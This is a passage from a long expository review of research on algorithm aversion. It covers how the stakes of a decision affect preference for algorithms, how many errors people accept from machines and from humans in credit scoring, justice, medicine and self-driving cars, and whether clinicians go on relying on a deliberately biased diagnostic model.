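Driving and recipe selection differ in much more than how bad a mistake can be. The three serious services affect people's physical safety or freedom, which raises moral questions that a weather forecast does not. A student may also dislike self-driving cars in particular, as many drivers in the surveys did, and would then reject the algorithm for driving even if crashes were harmless.

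The students may also have found the success rates more believable for some services than for others. Meteorologists already rely heavily on computers, so it is easy to accept that an algorithm forecasts better than a person. It is much harder to believe that a professional driver succeeds on only six journeys out of ten. Students who ignored that figure and relied on their own impression of human drivers would have had good reason to choose the human.

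To find out which difference mattered most, Filiz and colleagues divided the six services into two groups of three in all ten possible ways. Only the division into serious and trivial services produced a statistically significant difference at the 5% level. When they grouped the services by how widely algorithms already do the job, 68.5% chose the algorithm for the more established uses and 52.9% for the others, a difference that narrowly missed significance. Familiarity with the task and the need for human skills such as empathy made little difference.

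The researchers conclude that severity was the most important difference. But the ten comparisons cannot separate severity from other features that driving, MRI scans and criminal cases share. For example, a moral objection to letting machines decide about people's bodies and freedom would divide the services in the same way.

Another analysis used each student's own rating of seriousness instead of the two groups. For each additional point on the rating, the chance of choosing the algorithm was 3.9 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 0.5 to 7.3). The researchers argue that this result holds regardless of the service, but the service strongly influenced the ratings, so its other features could still be responsible. Anxious students might also have rated everything as more serious and been warier of algorithms, which would produce the same correlation.

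*The Tragedy of Algorithm Aversion*, a 2021 working paper by the team, stated that the two groups of services differed only in how serious the possible consequences were. Critics at two conferences disagreed, as did a journal reviewer, and the published article lists several of the other differences among its limitations.

### One business decision with two levels of severity

Three years later, two members of the team and two new colleagues ran an experiment that varied only the consequences of a decision. In *When it really matters*, Filiz, Kirchhoff and colleagues (2024) call the earlier criticism "certainly justified". They asked 150 students at the same university to imagine managing a large company that needed outside advice on a complicated decision. The students could follow either a respected management consultant, who was right in 60 out of 100 such cases, or a specialised computer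 program, which was right in 70.

Half the students read that the decision mattered little and would barely change the company's turnover and profit. The other half read that a wrong decision would cut both dramatically and could destroy the company. Everyone received €1 if the decision succeeded.

| Students | Chose the consultant, minor consequences | Chose the consultant, serious consequences |
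|---|---|---|
| All 150 | 13 of 75 (17.3%) | 23 of 75 (30.7%) |
| 99 business students | 6 of 52 (11.5%) | 17 of 47 (36.2%) |
| 51 other students | 7 of 23 (30.4%) | 6 of 28 (21.4%) |

The difference of 13 percentage points among all students is in the same direction as before, but the evidence for it is weak. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large in 5.6% of experiments, just above the usual threshold of 5%, and the confidence interval runs from roughly zero to 27 points. The researchers count the result as significant at a more lenient threshold of 10%.

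They put more weight on the business students, who they suggest were more familiar with such decisions. Among these students, the difference was large and unlikely to be due to chance. But subtracting them from the total shows that the other students chose the consultant slightly less often when the consequences were serious. Fifty-one people are too few to establish that the effect reverses outside business courses, but the overall result depends entirely on one group of students, and a larger experiment might not reproduce it.

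*Algorithm aversion depending on the consequences of a decision* (2026) is the journal version of this work. It reports the same 150 students, so it adds no independent evidence, but it adds a limitation. The payment was €1 for both decisions, so choosing the consultant cost a student 10 cents on average whether the company faced a small loss or ruin. The researchers propose showing each person both decisions and paying more for the serious one. As run, the experiment measures how people choose when an imaginary company bears the loss. They might be less willing to accept a lower chance of success if the loss were their own.

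Most students chose the program even when the company's survival was at stake. In the earlier experiment, students chose the algorithm about half the time even for serious services. If severity increases aversion, it does so for a minority. Both experiments involved students at a single German university.

### Public decisions from potholes to parole

People have less choice about government decisions. A prisoner, for example, cannot opt for a different parole system. Researchers can still ask whether people consider the way an authority decides legitimate. In *Governing algorithmic decisions*, Waldman and Martin (2022) asked this about five kinds of decision, using a vignette experiment with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. 400 other people had first rated how critical each decision was to someone's life. They rated fixing potholes least critical, funding schools and assigning police patrols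 in the middle, and granting health services and parole most critical.

In the main study, 294 people judged decisions by a computer program and 305 judged the same decisions by a group of people. Everyone rated 30 short descriptions, which varied in the decision, the data used to make it and the share of mistakes, from 10% to 50%. The descriptions of programs also varied in how the organisation supervised the program. Participants rated their agreement with the statement "this decision is legitimate" from −100 to 100.

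The last two columns below show how much lower the ratings were than for potholes, after accounting for the other details.

| Decision | Importance | Average legitimacy of the program | Drop for the program | Drop for people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which potholes to fix | −8.0 | 1.9 | – | – |
| How to fund schools | 42.3 | −7.8 | 9.6 | 7.3 |
| Where police patrol | 42.4 | −5.5 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| Which health services a patient gets | 66.9 | −11.3 | 13.3 | 12.0 |
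| Who gets parole | 66.2 | −13.5 | 13.6 | 9.8 |

Participants found a program's decisions less legitimate when the decision was important. They also found people's decisions less legitimate in the same cases, which a study of programs alone would not have shown. Legitimacy ratings fell only 1 to 5 points more for the program than for people, on a 200-point scale. Most of the effect therefore seems to come from participants holding all important decisions to a higher standard, not from a special objection to algorithms.

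Waldman and Martin also expected errors to lower a program's legitimacy more when the decision was more important. In the cost calculation, ten more errors per hundred decisions should be a much greater problem when L is large. In the experiment, though, each increase of ten percentage points in a program's error rate lowered its legitimacy by about the same amount for all five decisions, including 11.1 points for parole and 12.1 points for potholes.

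Participants rated the systems as if they subtracted one amount for the kind of decision and another for the number of mistakes, without weighting the mistakes by the harm they do. The format may partly explain this, since people who rate 30 brief descriptions in about ten minutes have little time to imagine a wrongly imprisoned person. The ratings also measured legitimacy, which is closer to acceptance than to trust.

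### Studies with null or opposite results

Other researchers have found that severity makes no difference, or even favours AI. *Application of artificial intelligence* (Klein, Depping and colleagues, 2023) describes an influential study by Araujo and colleagues (2020), who gave people in the Netherlands scenarios about decisions in the media, health and justice. Participants saw high-impact decisions by AI as less risky than the same decisions by human experts, but saw no difference when the impact was low.

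The cost calculation would predict this for people who believe that AI makes fewer mistakes. But the scenarios varied more than severity. According to Klein and colleagues, the AI made a far-reaching decision directly in the high-impact scenarios but only made a recommendation in the low-impact ones. The participants also rated risk rather than choosing between the AI and the expert. A person may consider a machine less risky and still want a human to decide, just as the patients asked to imagine an AI as accurate as a doctor still wanted the doctor to have the final say.

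Klein and colleagues tested the idea in a new setting with 221 people in Germany. Participants imagined applying for a job. In the high-impact version, software chose the best applicant and immediately sent an employment contract. In the low-impact version, it invited the best three to an interview. Perceived risk averaged 48.6 in the high-impact version and 70.2 in the low-impact one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

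Their result is weak evidence for or against algorithm aversion. Every participant received good news, either a job or an interview, so nobody had to imagine being harmed by a mistake. Both versions also described the software as intelligent, reliable and transparent, and neither included a human recruiter for comparison.

A study by Renier, Schmid Mast and Bekbergenova varied how much an algorithm's error harmed the person affected, using examples such as a wrongly denied job contract or loan. Filiz and colleagues report that the severity of the error did not affect how strongly participants demanded improvements to the algorithm. They point out that these participants had no payment at stake and no clear evidence that the algorithm was the better option. Those conditions might explain the null result, but it could also mean that severity matters only in some kinds of experiment.

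People may care less about who decides when they stand to gain. Radboud University's *People are open to algorithms if they benefit from them* summarises a 2023 study by Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen. According to the study's title, benefits and control, not the decision-maker, determine whether people accept automated decisions. Schaap says that the objections to algorithms common in public debate disappear in concrete situations, where people concentrate on what they can gain. This agrees with the cost calculation's emphasis on outcomes, although a larger gain is not the same as a more serious loss.

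These results do not support a general rule that people distrust models more as the stakes rise. The clearest evidence for such a rule compares different services, which can differ in more than their stakes, and the experiment that removed this problem found a smaller and less certain effect. The study from the Netherlands that found the opposite has a similar problem, because it combined impact with how much the AI decided on its own.

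### Possible reasons for greater aversion at high stakes

If some people do become more averse to models when the consequences are serious, there are several possible reasons. Each affects the calculation of harm from errors differently and suggests a different test.

| Explanation | Effect in the calculation | A test that could detect it |
|---|---|---|
| People doubt the stated error rate | They use a higher m than the stated one | Let them check the model's record |
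| They want someone to blame | c grows with the harm | Name a person who will answer for the model's mistakes |
| They think the case is unique | They use a higher m for this case | Compare a decision about one case with a rule for thousands |
| They object morally to machines deciding | c grows with the moral weight of the decision | Compare equally costly decisions with and without a moral aspect |

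#### Doubt about the stated error rate

Because of the card draw in the 2020 experiment, students could be sure that they had a 70% chance of winning €4, but not that an algorithm would really read scans better than a doctor. A student who doubted that the algorithm was better still had a reason to choose it, because it paid 40 cents more on average. Like the convenience in the earlier example, that money might outweigh doubts about an algorithm that selects recipes, but not about one that could miss a tumour.

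The 2024 experiment kept the decision the same in both versions, but students could still have had the same doubts about the program in each and acted on them only when the company's survival was at risk. The researchers could have checked this simply by asking students what they believed the success rates were, but they did not.

*Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025) offers a way to separate doubt about algorithms' ability from dislike of them. In its model, a person approves a piece of work if its expected quality exceeds a threshold, c, that reflects their dislike of its source. When people have little information about quality, they rely on their prior beliefs about how able humans and algorithms are. More precise information makes these beliefs matter less but leaves the dislike unchanged, so aversion that fades as information improves must come from doubt.

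Antoniou tested the model by having participants judge answers to five economic questions, attributed to either economists or chatbots. Participants did not favour the economists' answers, so there was no aversion to divide into doubt and dislike. A wrong judgement about an economics answer also harms nobody. The method would be more informative in an experiment that raised the stakes and varied how much people knew about the machine-learning model's record.

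#### The wish for someone to blame

People may want a human to decide so that someone can be held responsible for a disaster. The discrimination studies described earlier make this somewhat plausible, since people were less outraged at an algorithm than at a human and held a company less liable when an algorithm had done the screening. A patient who expects similar reactions to a medical error might prefer a doctor who can be sued. A manager might also find it easier to defend following a respected consultant than following a computer program, especially if the company collapses.

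But blame can also make a model more attractive to the person in charge. Maasland and Weißmüller (2022), in *Blame the Machine*, tested whether managers would hand unpleasant decisions to an algorithm to avoid responsibility. They asked 288 students and young professionals in Germany to imagine evaluating software engineers at a large company. Some participants were evaluating the engineers for promotion and others for dismissal. Some could try out the algorithm before deciding whether to use it.

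Participants tended to delegate dismissals to the algorithm more than promotions, but this depended heavily on whether they had tried it and on their confidence in forecasts by machines and humans. Maasland and Weißmüller conclude that aversion to the algorithm outweighed the wish to shift blame. Dismissing someone is more unpleasant than promoting them, but wrongly denying a promotion can also be serious, so the experiment varied unpleasantness more than severity.

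Someone affected by a decision may want a human whom they can hold responsible, while the person making it may want to pass the responsibility to a machine. The Ostfalia students played the decision-maker in both experiments, and the instructions did not mention that anyone would hold them to account, so their choices cannot show how much either motive matters.

#### The belief that a case is unique

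People may think that a success rate of 70% does not apply to them because it is an average. Maasland and Weißmüller list this among the explanations proposed by earlier researchers, who suggested that people see algorithms as unable to take account of individual circumstances. A patient with an unusual combination of illnesses may be right to worry about this, particularly if the model learned from few similar patients. For most people, though, the belief must be mistaken, since a majority cannot all be unfavourable exceptions to the average.

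This belief might matter more when the stakes are high, because people pay more attention to the details of a serious illness than to those of their taste in recipes. The 2020 experiment was poorly suited to detecting it because the students chose a service for a whole business and had no case of their own, although they could have imagined that each customer's case was special.

Comparing people who make a decision with people affected by it could provide some evidence on whether a belief in one's own uniqueness causes aversion to algorithms. Filiz and colleagues report that Utz, Wolfers and Göritz made this comparison in three scenarios. The person's role clearly influenced the choice between a human and an algorithm in only one, the allocation of ventilators to Covid-19 patients. If the belief were a major cause of aversion, the role would probably matter more often. But people affected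 by a decision also have a personal stake in it, so even the ventilator result does not isolate the effect of the belief.

#### Moral objections to machines deciding

Some people may think that a machine should not decide whether a person goes free or receives treatment, however accurate it is. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) note that concern about the ethics of relying on algorithms for important decisions had appeared as an explanation for distrust of algorithms by 1979, but that nobody had properly tested it. Antoniou cites Gogoll and Uhl (2018), who found that people were reluctant to delegate moral decisions to a machine.

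A moral objection to judging people by machine fits the 2020 experiment well, since the students rejected the algorithm most often when the task was evaluating criminal cases. It fits the 2024 experiment less well, because a company's choice between two sources of business advice has little obvious moral content, unless the students were thinking of employees who would lose their jobs. If severity did increase aversion in the 2024 experiment, something other than this objection must have contributed.

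Waldman and Martin found that participants considered a program's decisions more legitimate if the organisation hired a professional to oversee them than if it only told citizens about the program. The difference was 2 points for potholes, 13 for health services and 19 for parole. With this oversight, the importance of the decision no longer clearly affected the program's legitimacy.

The descriptions gave the same range of error rates with and without human oversight, so participants had no stated reason to expect fewer mistakes with it. This makes it less likely that they were only weighing the harm from errors. They may have objected to leaving the decision to a machine alone, or wanted a person to answer for it. They may also have assumed that the overseer would notice unusual cases or correct the kinds of mistakes described. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations, because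 each would lead participants to prefer human oversight.

A more informative experiment would keep both the field and the task the same. Filiz and colleagues suggest comparing MRI scans for a life-threatening illness with scans for a less serious one. Researchers could let half the participants check the program's record on similar patients, and tell half of each group that a named doctor would be responsible for any mistake. If checking the record removed the effect of severity, the most likely cause would be doubt about accuracy. If only naming a responsible doctor removed it, the wish for someone to blame would be a better explanation. If the effect remained despite both changes, it would suggest a moral objection or a belief that even a good record is too little evidence about the patient in question.

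## Surveys of how many errors people will accept

In the choice experiments, researchers told people how often a model erred and recorded whether they chose it. Other researchers have asked people how many mistakes they would accept. Most people name a figure well below the error rates of the models in use. But when asked the same question about humans, people often name a limit that humans do not meet either.

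### Expected and accepted errors in Germany

*People underestimate the errors made by algorithms for credit scoring and recidivism* (Rebitschek, Gigerenzer and Wagner, 2021) reports a survey of a representative sample of 3,086 adults in Germany. Interviewers asked about four predictions: whether someone will fail to repay a debt, whether an offender will commit another crime, whether a job applicant is suitable, and whether a person with health insurance lives healthily. Two of the questions named real systems, the German agency Schufa's credit score and the COMPAS risk score.

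For the credit score, respondents imagined 100 insolvent people and estimated how many of them the Schufa would wrongly assess as solvent. They then gave the highest number they would accept. They also answered both questions about solvent people wrongly assessed as insolvent. The questions about the other three predictions followed the same format. Everyone answered the credit questions, but for the other predictions the researchers randomly assigned people to questions about either a computer program or a human expert.

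On average, respondents expected algorithms to get about 25% of cases wrong, but would accept only 5% to 7%. The table shows the gap between the expected and accepted error rates in percentage points. A false positive means wrongly judging someone suitable in the jobs case, and wrongly judging someone healthy in the health case.

| Prediction by an algorithm | Gap for false positives | Gap for false negatives |
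|---|---|---|
| Credit default | 14 | 14 |
| Job suitability | 17 | 17 |
| Healthy behaviour | 17 | 16 |
| Reoffending | 18 | 21 |

So most people already believed that these systems made more mistakes than they should. In a representative survey of 1,503 US adults in May 2025, 70% said that generative AI also makes mistakes at least sometimes, according to *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026).

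German respondents who had been unemployed in the previous ten years were more willing to let an algorithm pass unsuitable applicants, a mistake that could benefit them. But self-interest does not explain the answers about credit. Respondents accepted more false alarms than missed defaulters, although about 98% of people do not default and can only suffer from false alarms. Rebitschek and colleagues suggest that people worry more about harm to the economy than to themselves. Respondents may also have overlooked how rare default is.

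### What the limits mean for people who are flagged

The rarity of default matters because a low error rate can still produce many false alarms. In a typical group of 1,000 people, 21 default within a year and 979 do not. The average respondent required the score to catch about 20 of the 21, and tolerated false alarms for about 58 of the 979. A score that only just met both limits would flag 78 people, and the share of them who would really default is

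20 / (20 + 58) = 26%

About three out of four people flagged would therefore be false alarms, even though the score wrongly flags only 6% of those who repay.

The paper reports a much higher figure for the same share, 63%, because the researchers calculated the share separately for each respondent and then averaged the results. Suppose two respondents both want 20 defaulters caught, but one tolerates no false alarms and the other tolerates 116. The first is asking for a score that is right for 100% of the people it flags, and the second for one that is right for 15%. Those shares average 57%. Yet the respondents tolerate 58 false alarms on average, and a score that caught 20 defaulters with 58 false alarms would be right for only 26% of the people it flagged. Respondents who tolerate few or no false alarms therefore raise the 63% figure above the share for a score operating at the average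 limits.

For reoffending, the corresponding average is 91%. Most of the difference from the lending average comes from how common the two outcomes are, rather than from people holding courts to a much higher standard than lenders. About 306 in 1,000 offenders reoffend within four years, while 21 in 1,000 borrowers default within one. If a score is wrong for 6% of the people who go on to reoffend or default and 6% of those who don't, 87% of the offenders it flags will reoffend, but only about 25% of the borrowers it flags will default.

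Real scores are much less accurate than people require. Researchers often summarise a score's accuracy with a number called the AUC, which is the chance that the score ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen person who repays. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect score gives 1. Rebitschek and colleagues convert respondents' answers into this measure with an approximation that amounts to

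AUC = 1 − (false positive rate + false negative rate) / 2

Error rates of 6% correspond to an AUC of 0.94. The Schufa reports an AUC of 0.81 for its score, and independent studies found 0.68 for COMPAS. If both kinds of error are equally common, these figures imply error rates of 19% and 32%. The table applies the error rates to 1,000 people.

| | Error rate | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are right |
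|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit default, accepted | about 6% | 20 | 58 | 26% |
| Credit default, Schufa's accuracy | 19% | 17 | 186 | 8% |
| Reoffending, accepted | about 6% | 288 | 42 | 87% |
| Reoffending, COMPAS's accuracy | 32% | 208 | 222 | 48% |

The figures for the real scores are only illustrations, because a lender or court can choose a stricter cut-off and flag fewer people. But a stricter cut-off also misses more of the people who will default or reoffend, so neither score could meet both limits at once.

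The paper's title states that people underestimate these errors. This is clearly true of COMPAS, which 61.0% of respondents thought more accurate than it is. For the Schufa, 45.5% overestimated the accuracy and 33.0% underestimated it, and the average estimate was almost exactly right. Better-educated people were more likely to overestimate the accuracy of both scores. If the public learned the true error rates, many of those who overestimated the accuracy would find that the systems are even further from meeting their limits than they had thought.

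It is less clear that they would then reject the systems. Respondents could ask for fewer errors without weighing any drawback, because nobody told them that reducing one kind of mistake usually increases the other, or that the alternative might be a bank clerk who makes more of both. They may have been describing how good they would like a model to be, rather than the point at which they would refuse to accept it.

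### Whether machines face a stricter limit

People may be just as strict with humans as with algorithms, so a low limit for algorithms does not by itself indicate distrust of machines. The German survey found no consistent difference between the limits for the two. Respondents accepted slightly fewer errors from algorithms than from personnel managers in judging job applicants, but there was little difference in judging who would reoffend. People over 29 accepted one or two more errors per 100 from humans than from algorithms, while younger people accepted about four more from algorithms.

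A hospital radiology department in Copenhagen introduced an AI that diagnoses osteoarthritis of the knee from X-rays, and it misclassified the first patient. This prompted Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues to poll their coworkers at a morning conference in February 2022, as they describe in *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* (2023). The 44 people in the analysis, who included secretaries as well as radiologists, would accept errors in 11.3% of cases from human readers but only 6.8% from AI.

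The researchers excluded one person who would accept error rates of 30% from humans and 80% from AI. Including that person would reduce the gap from 4.5 to about 3.3 percentage points. Earlier research had found error rates of 10% to 14% for human readers and 13% for this AI. The AI therefore performed about as well as the humans, but made nearly twice as many errors as the staff would accept from it.

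In the Danish poll, everyone gave a limit for humans and then one for AI, so they could compare the two. In the German survey, each person answered about only one of the two, except in the questions on credit. This and the choice of subject could each explain some of the difference between the results, since none of the German questions were about diagnosing a disease.

In a more recent Swedish survey, *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI*, Arvidsson, Widén and colleagues (2026) sent questionnaires to random samples of 500 physicians and 500 other adults in 2025. Each questionnaire described three tasks, such as deciding how urgently a patient with chest pain needs care, and stated how well humans perform them. Respondents then gave the largest number of cases that an AI should be allowed to miss or refer unnecessarily. For every task, both groups required the AI to be more accurate than humans.

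Many members of the public wanted the AI to miss no cases of serious chest pain, while physicians accepted a small margin of error, according to the University of Gothenburg's *AI must outperform physicians*. Physicians may be more aware that a system can avoid missing anyone only by sending many healthy people for tests. The response rate was 45% among physicians and 31% among the public, so people with strong views may be overrepresented.

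Some specialists set an even higher standard. Partridge, Janda and colleagues (2025), in *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, surveyed 122 Australian dermatologists and trainees in 2024. For AI that helps a dermatologist make a diagnosis, 52% wanted it to be at least as accurate as the best dermatologist. Only 38% wanted this for AI that helps less specialised health workers screen for melanoma, perhaps because a tool that is no better than an average specialist can still improve a nurse's work.

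*A survey of clinicians on the use of artificial intelligence*, an earlier Australian survey, found that 63% of dermatologists demanded that diagnostic AI at least match the best dermatologists. The fall to 52% might mean that they have become more tolerant, but with samples this small it could also be due to chance. The earlier survey also covered eye doctors and radiologists, and 80.1% of all participants wanted AI that supports diagnosis to outperform the average specialist.

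Interviews with Swedish women about breast screening suggest why people might hold a machine to a stricter standard. *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography* reports that the women were much more willing to accept a missed cancer from a radiologist than from an AI. They considered it human to make mistakes, but expected health care technology to work without errors and saw little reason to introduce it otherwise. Two of them gave a reason to set a stricter limit even for an AI as accurate as a radiologist. A radiologist having a bad day misses a few cancers, while a flaw in a widely used program could repeat the same mistake in every hospital that uses it.

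Patients can also be indifferent to who reads their scans. Clinton, Foss and Bloomfield (2026), in *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions*, ran a conjoint experiment with 181 readers of a newsletter from the Macular Society, a British charity for people with macular disease, which damages central vision. Participants ranked 13 ways of deciding from eye scans whether a patient needs more treatment. The options varied in who read the scan first, how often the result was wrong, how long the result took and whether anyone checked it.

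From the rankings, the researchers calculated a utility score for each feature, which measures how desirable it was.

| Change | Gain in average utility |
|---|---|
| Error rate of 5% instead of 20% | 1.79 |
| Second check by AI instead of no check | 2.39 |
| Second check by a human instead of no check | 2.55 |
| First reading by a human instead of AI | 0.02 |

Reducing errors mattered far more to these patients than having a human read the scan. They had to give up one advantage to get another, as people do when they choose a real service, whereas the Danish staff could ask for fewer errors without giving anything up. But the patients were not a typical group, since they chose to take part, 72% knew what AI was, and about half of those who started the survey did not finish it. Several also wrote that they wanted a human to make the final decision, with AI assisting.

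### The safety demanded of self-driving cars

In *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) asked Americans how safe a self-driving car would have to be before they would ride in it. Only 11% of respondents in their first study would ride in a car that had 10% fewer accidents than the average driver. The researchers cite an estimate by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, that introducing such cars early instead of waiting for nearly perfect ones would save hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years.

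They tested two explanations, algorithm aversion and drivers' overestimation of their own skill. Drivers who believe they are much safer than average have a reason to demand more from the car, because if they are right, switching to one that is only slightly safer than average would increase their risk. In the second study, the typical respondent claimed to be safer than 76% of US drivers. Respondents who rated themselves more highly also demanded more safety from the car, although people who tend to choose high numbers on any scale could produce the same pattern.

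The third study tested the overconfidence explanation with an experiment. The researchers told about half of the 1,925 participants that most people wrongly think they are better than average, with driving as one of the examples. These participants then rated their own driving lower, at the 61st percentile on average, compared with the 73rd for the others. They also demanded less safety from a human taxi driver, but about the same from a self-driving car. Overconfidence may contribute to the demand for safety, but reducing it did not make people detectably more willing to ride in a self-driving car.

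Across the third study, people wanted a self-driving car to be safer than 79% of drivers and a human taxi driver to be safer than 68%. Each person answered about only one of the two, so the gap can't come from comparing them directly, as it might in the Danish poll. But people also wanted the human driver to be much safer than average. If the average driver is at the 50th percentile, people wanted the self-driving car to be 29 percentile points above average and the taxi driver 18, so they wanted more than half of the car's extra safety from a human driver too.

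Two surveys in Asia used a different method and found a larger gap. *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (Liu, Yang and Xu, 2019) surveyed 499 people in China, and *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers* (Liu, Wang and Vincent) repeated the survey with 549 people in South Korea. Participants rated how acceptable they found a series of death rates, such as one death a year for every 10,000 people, rather than naming a limit themselves. Some judged a world of human drivers and others a world of self-driving cars. The researchers then calculated the death rate that a given share of each group would accept. The rate for self-driving cars was roughly a fifth of the rate for human drivers.

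This result compares two limits that people stated, and actual human drivers exceed both. It is often summarised, less precisely, as a demand for cars four to five times as safe as human drivers.

| Traffic deaths per million people a year | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|
| Half would accept from self-driving cars | 2.2 | 0.5 |
| Half would accept from human drivers | 10 | 2.1 |
| Actual rate | 85 | 188 |

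Half of the South Koreans would accept self-driving cars only if they were about 38 times as safe as human drivers are now, and half of the Chinese participants only if they were 376 times as safe. But these people already live with human drivers who kill more people than half of them would accept, 8 times as many in South Korea and about 90 times as many in China. Liu and colleagues point out that people put up with such risks because driving benefits them. People in the German survey could likewise use a system that makes more errors than they called acceptable.

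Lower trust appears to explain some of why people accept less risk from machines than from human drivers. In another study, 292 Chinese students imagined a taxi ride with either a human driver or a self-driving car, and read that the ride was exactly as safe as one with the average driver. They found the risk of the self-driving car less acceptable, and a mediation analysis linked this to lower trust in how it would drive, not to greater fear. As with the earlier mediation analyses, finding the risk less acceptable could instead have lowered their trust.

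Some people may not accept a self-driving car at any level of safety. In an August 2025 YouGov poll of 1,002 US adults, 53% said they would not be comfortable in a driverless taxi under any circumstances. According to hi-tech.ua's *Robotaxis still not mainstream*, 32% of respondents in another US poll would choose a human driver even if driverless taxis were cheaper and guaranteed to be safe. Fewer crashes alone would not persuade these people, unless they chose a human driver because they doubted the guarantee and would believe a long safety record.

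### Larger errors and less excusable ones

People mind some mistakes more than others, which an error rate doesn't capture. *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains* (Dietvorst and Bharti, 2020) reports nine studies with 4,820 participants, which found that each additional unit of forecast error bothers people less than the one before. For example, missing by 2 instead of 0 bothers people much more than missing by 12 instead of 10.

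This can lead people to reject the more accurate forecaster. Suppose an algorithm always misses by 4, while a person is exactly right half the time and misses by 10 the other half. If someone's dissatisfaction grows with the square root of the error, which is one simple way to represent this pattern, they will prefer the person.

| | Average error | Average dissatisfaction (√error) |
|---|---|---|
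| Algorithm, always off by 4 | 4 | 2.0 |
| Person, off by 0 or 10 | 5 | 1.6 |

The effect should be stronger when the outcome is hard to predict, because even the best possible algorithm will then rarely be exactly right. To test this, the researchers had people choose between their own forecasts and those of an algorithm using the best possible strategy. Chicago Booth reports that more people chose their own forecasts as the outcomes became less predictable. They did so even when they recognised that the algorithm was better on average, because they thought their own forecasts were more likely to be perfect.

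Dietvorst (2025) found the same preference in 16 further studies, reported in *Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions*. Participants often predicted the single most likely outcome, and they preferred models that did the same over models designed to avoid large errors. This helps explain why people may keep a strict limit on errors even as models improve. Nobody can predict with certainty whether a person will reoffend, so even an ideal model would make errors. Some people might still prefer a judge they believe could get the case exactly right.

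Dietvorst and Bharti expect their result to apply to medical decisions, but it should apply only where an answer can be nearly right, such as an estimate of how long a patient will live. If the question is whether a tumour is present, the answer is either right or wrong, so the forecaster with the lower error rate is also more likely to be exactly right. Someone who cares most about being exactly right should therefore choose that forecaster.

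For yes-or-no decisions, people may judge mistakes by how excusable they seem. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) describes experiments in which participants rated an AI that looks for people on railway tracks. They gave it an average rating of about 95 when it found everyone and about 70 when it missed people who were barely visible, so even understandable mistakes lowered its rating. The size of the drop depended on the kind of mistake as well as the number, and participants were less critical when the AI lost sight of someone only briefly.

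### Tolerated differences between groups

None of these surveys asked how much more often a model may make mistakes for one group than for another. The German questions came close, since they separated errors affecting people who repay from errors affecting people who default. But they did not divide either category by sex, race or age, so the answers indicate how much inaccuracy people tolerate but don't measure how much bias they would accept.

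A limit on the overall error rate protects small groups especially poorly. If a diagnostic model is wrong for 5% of 900 patients from a majority group and 15% of 100 patients from a minority group, its overall error rate is 6%, about what the German respondents would accept. Someone who accepts 6% might reject this model if they saw the error rate for each group.

The investment game described earlier shows that some people will give up money to avoid unequal results, but it cannot show how large a difference in missed cancers they would accept. More recent surveys have not measured this either. *Accuracy Standards for AI at Work vs. Personal Life* (2026) found that people demand more accuracy from AI at work than in their private lives, and that those with stricter standards at work rely on AI less. It asked about accuracy as a whole and recommended that future studies measure the components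 of accuracy, including bias, separately.

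## Experiments on whether people stop relying on a biased model

People who say in surveys that a model should make almost no mistakes may still follow one that makes many. Bias can reduce the use of models only if people who work with a biased model at some point stop following its advice. Several teams have tested whether they do by giving people biased advice and recording their decisions. Many participants followed the advice, some because they did not notice the bias and others even though they had noticed mistakes.

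### Clinicians with a biased diagnostic model

Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested whether clinicians would resist a biased model while diagnosing patients. The 457 participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants (University of Michigan, *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*). They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at chest X-rays and judged how likely each of three diseases was to be the cause.

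Each clinician assessed two patients without a model, three with a standard model and three with a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Another tended to diagnose heart failure in overweight people, according to Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023). About half the clinicians also saw a heatmap, which coloured the parts of the X-ray that had most influenced the model.

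| Help from a model | Diagnostic accuracy | Change from working alone, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | – |
| Standard model | 75.9% | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) |
| Standard model with heatmap | 77.4% | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased model with heatmap | 63.9% | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

If the clinicians had recognised the biased advice and ignored it, their accuracy would have stayed near 73%. The heatmaps should have helped, because they showed the biased model responding to signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of to the lungs. But they improved accuracy with the biased model by only 2.3 points, which could be due to chance. Even an improvement of 7.2 points, the top of the confidence interval, would have left the clinicians less accurate than they were on their own.

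The clinicians saw only three biased predictions, so they had little chance to notice a pattern. Many were not looking for one, since 66.7% did not know that an AI model could be systematically biased by patients' demographics, according to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. The experiment therefore shows how clinicians respond when they have to detect bias unaided, but not what they do once they know about it. It also did not include an unbiased model that made as many mistakes, so the fall in accuracy may reflect a general tendency to follow wrong advice.

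Doctors do follow wrong advice in other experiments. In *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, a 2021 pilot study, 50 general practitioners diagnosed skin lesions before and after seeing what they believed was an AI's opinion. When that opinion was wrong, correct diagnoses fell by 24 percentage points and correct treatment plans by 29. The doctors' confidence in their decisions rose by 5.7 points.

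Doctors' opinions of AI may also be a poor guide to how much it influences them. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023) describes an experiment in which 86 intensive-care doctors chose doses of two drugs for 16 patients each. The AI's suggestions changed their prescriptions significantly, but the size of the change did not correlate with the doctors' attitudes to AI. Doctors who found the AI's explanations useful did not follow its suggestions more closely either. A study of this size could have missed a weak relationship, but a hospital could not safely assume from these results that sceptical staff will resist a faulty model.

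### Judging the accuracy of a risk score

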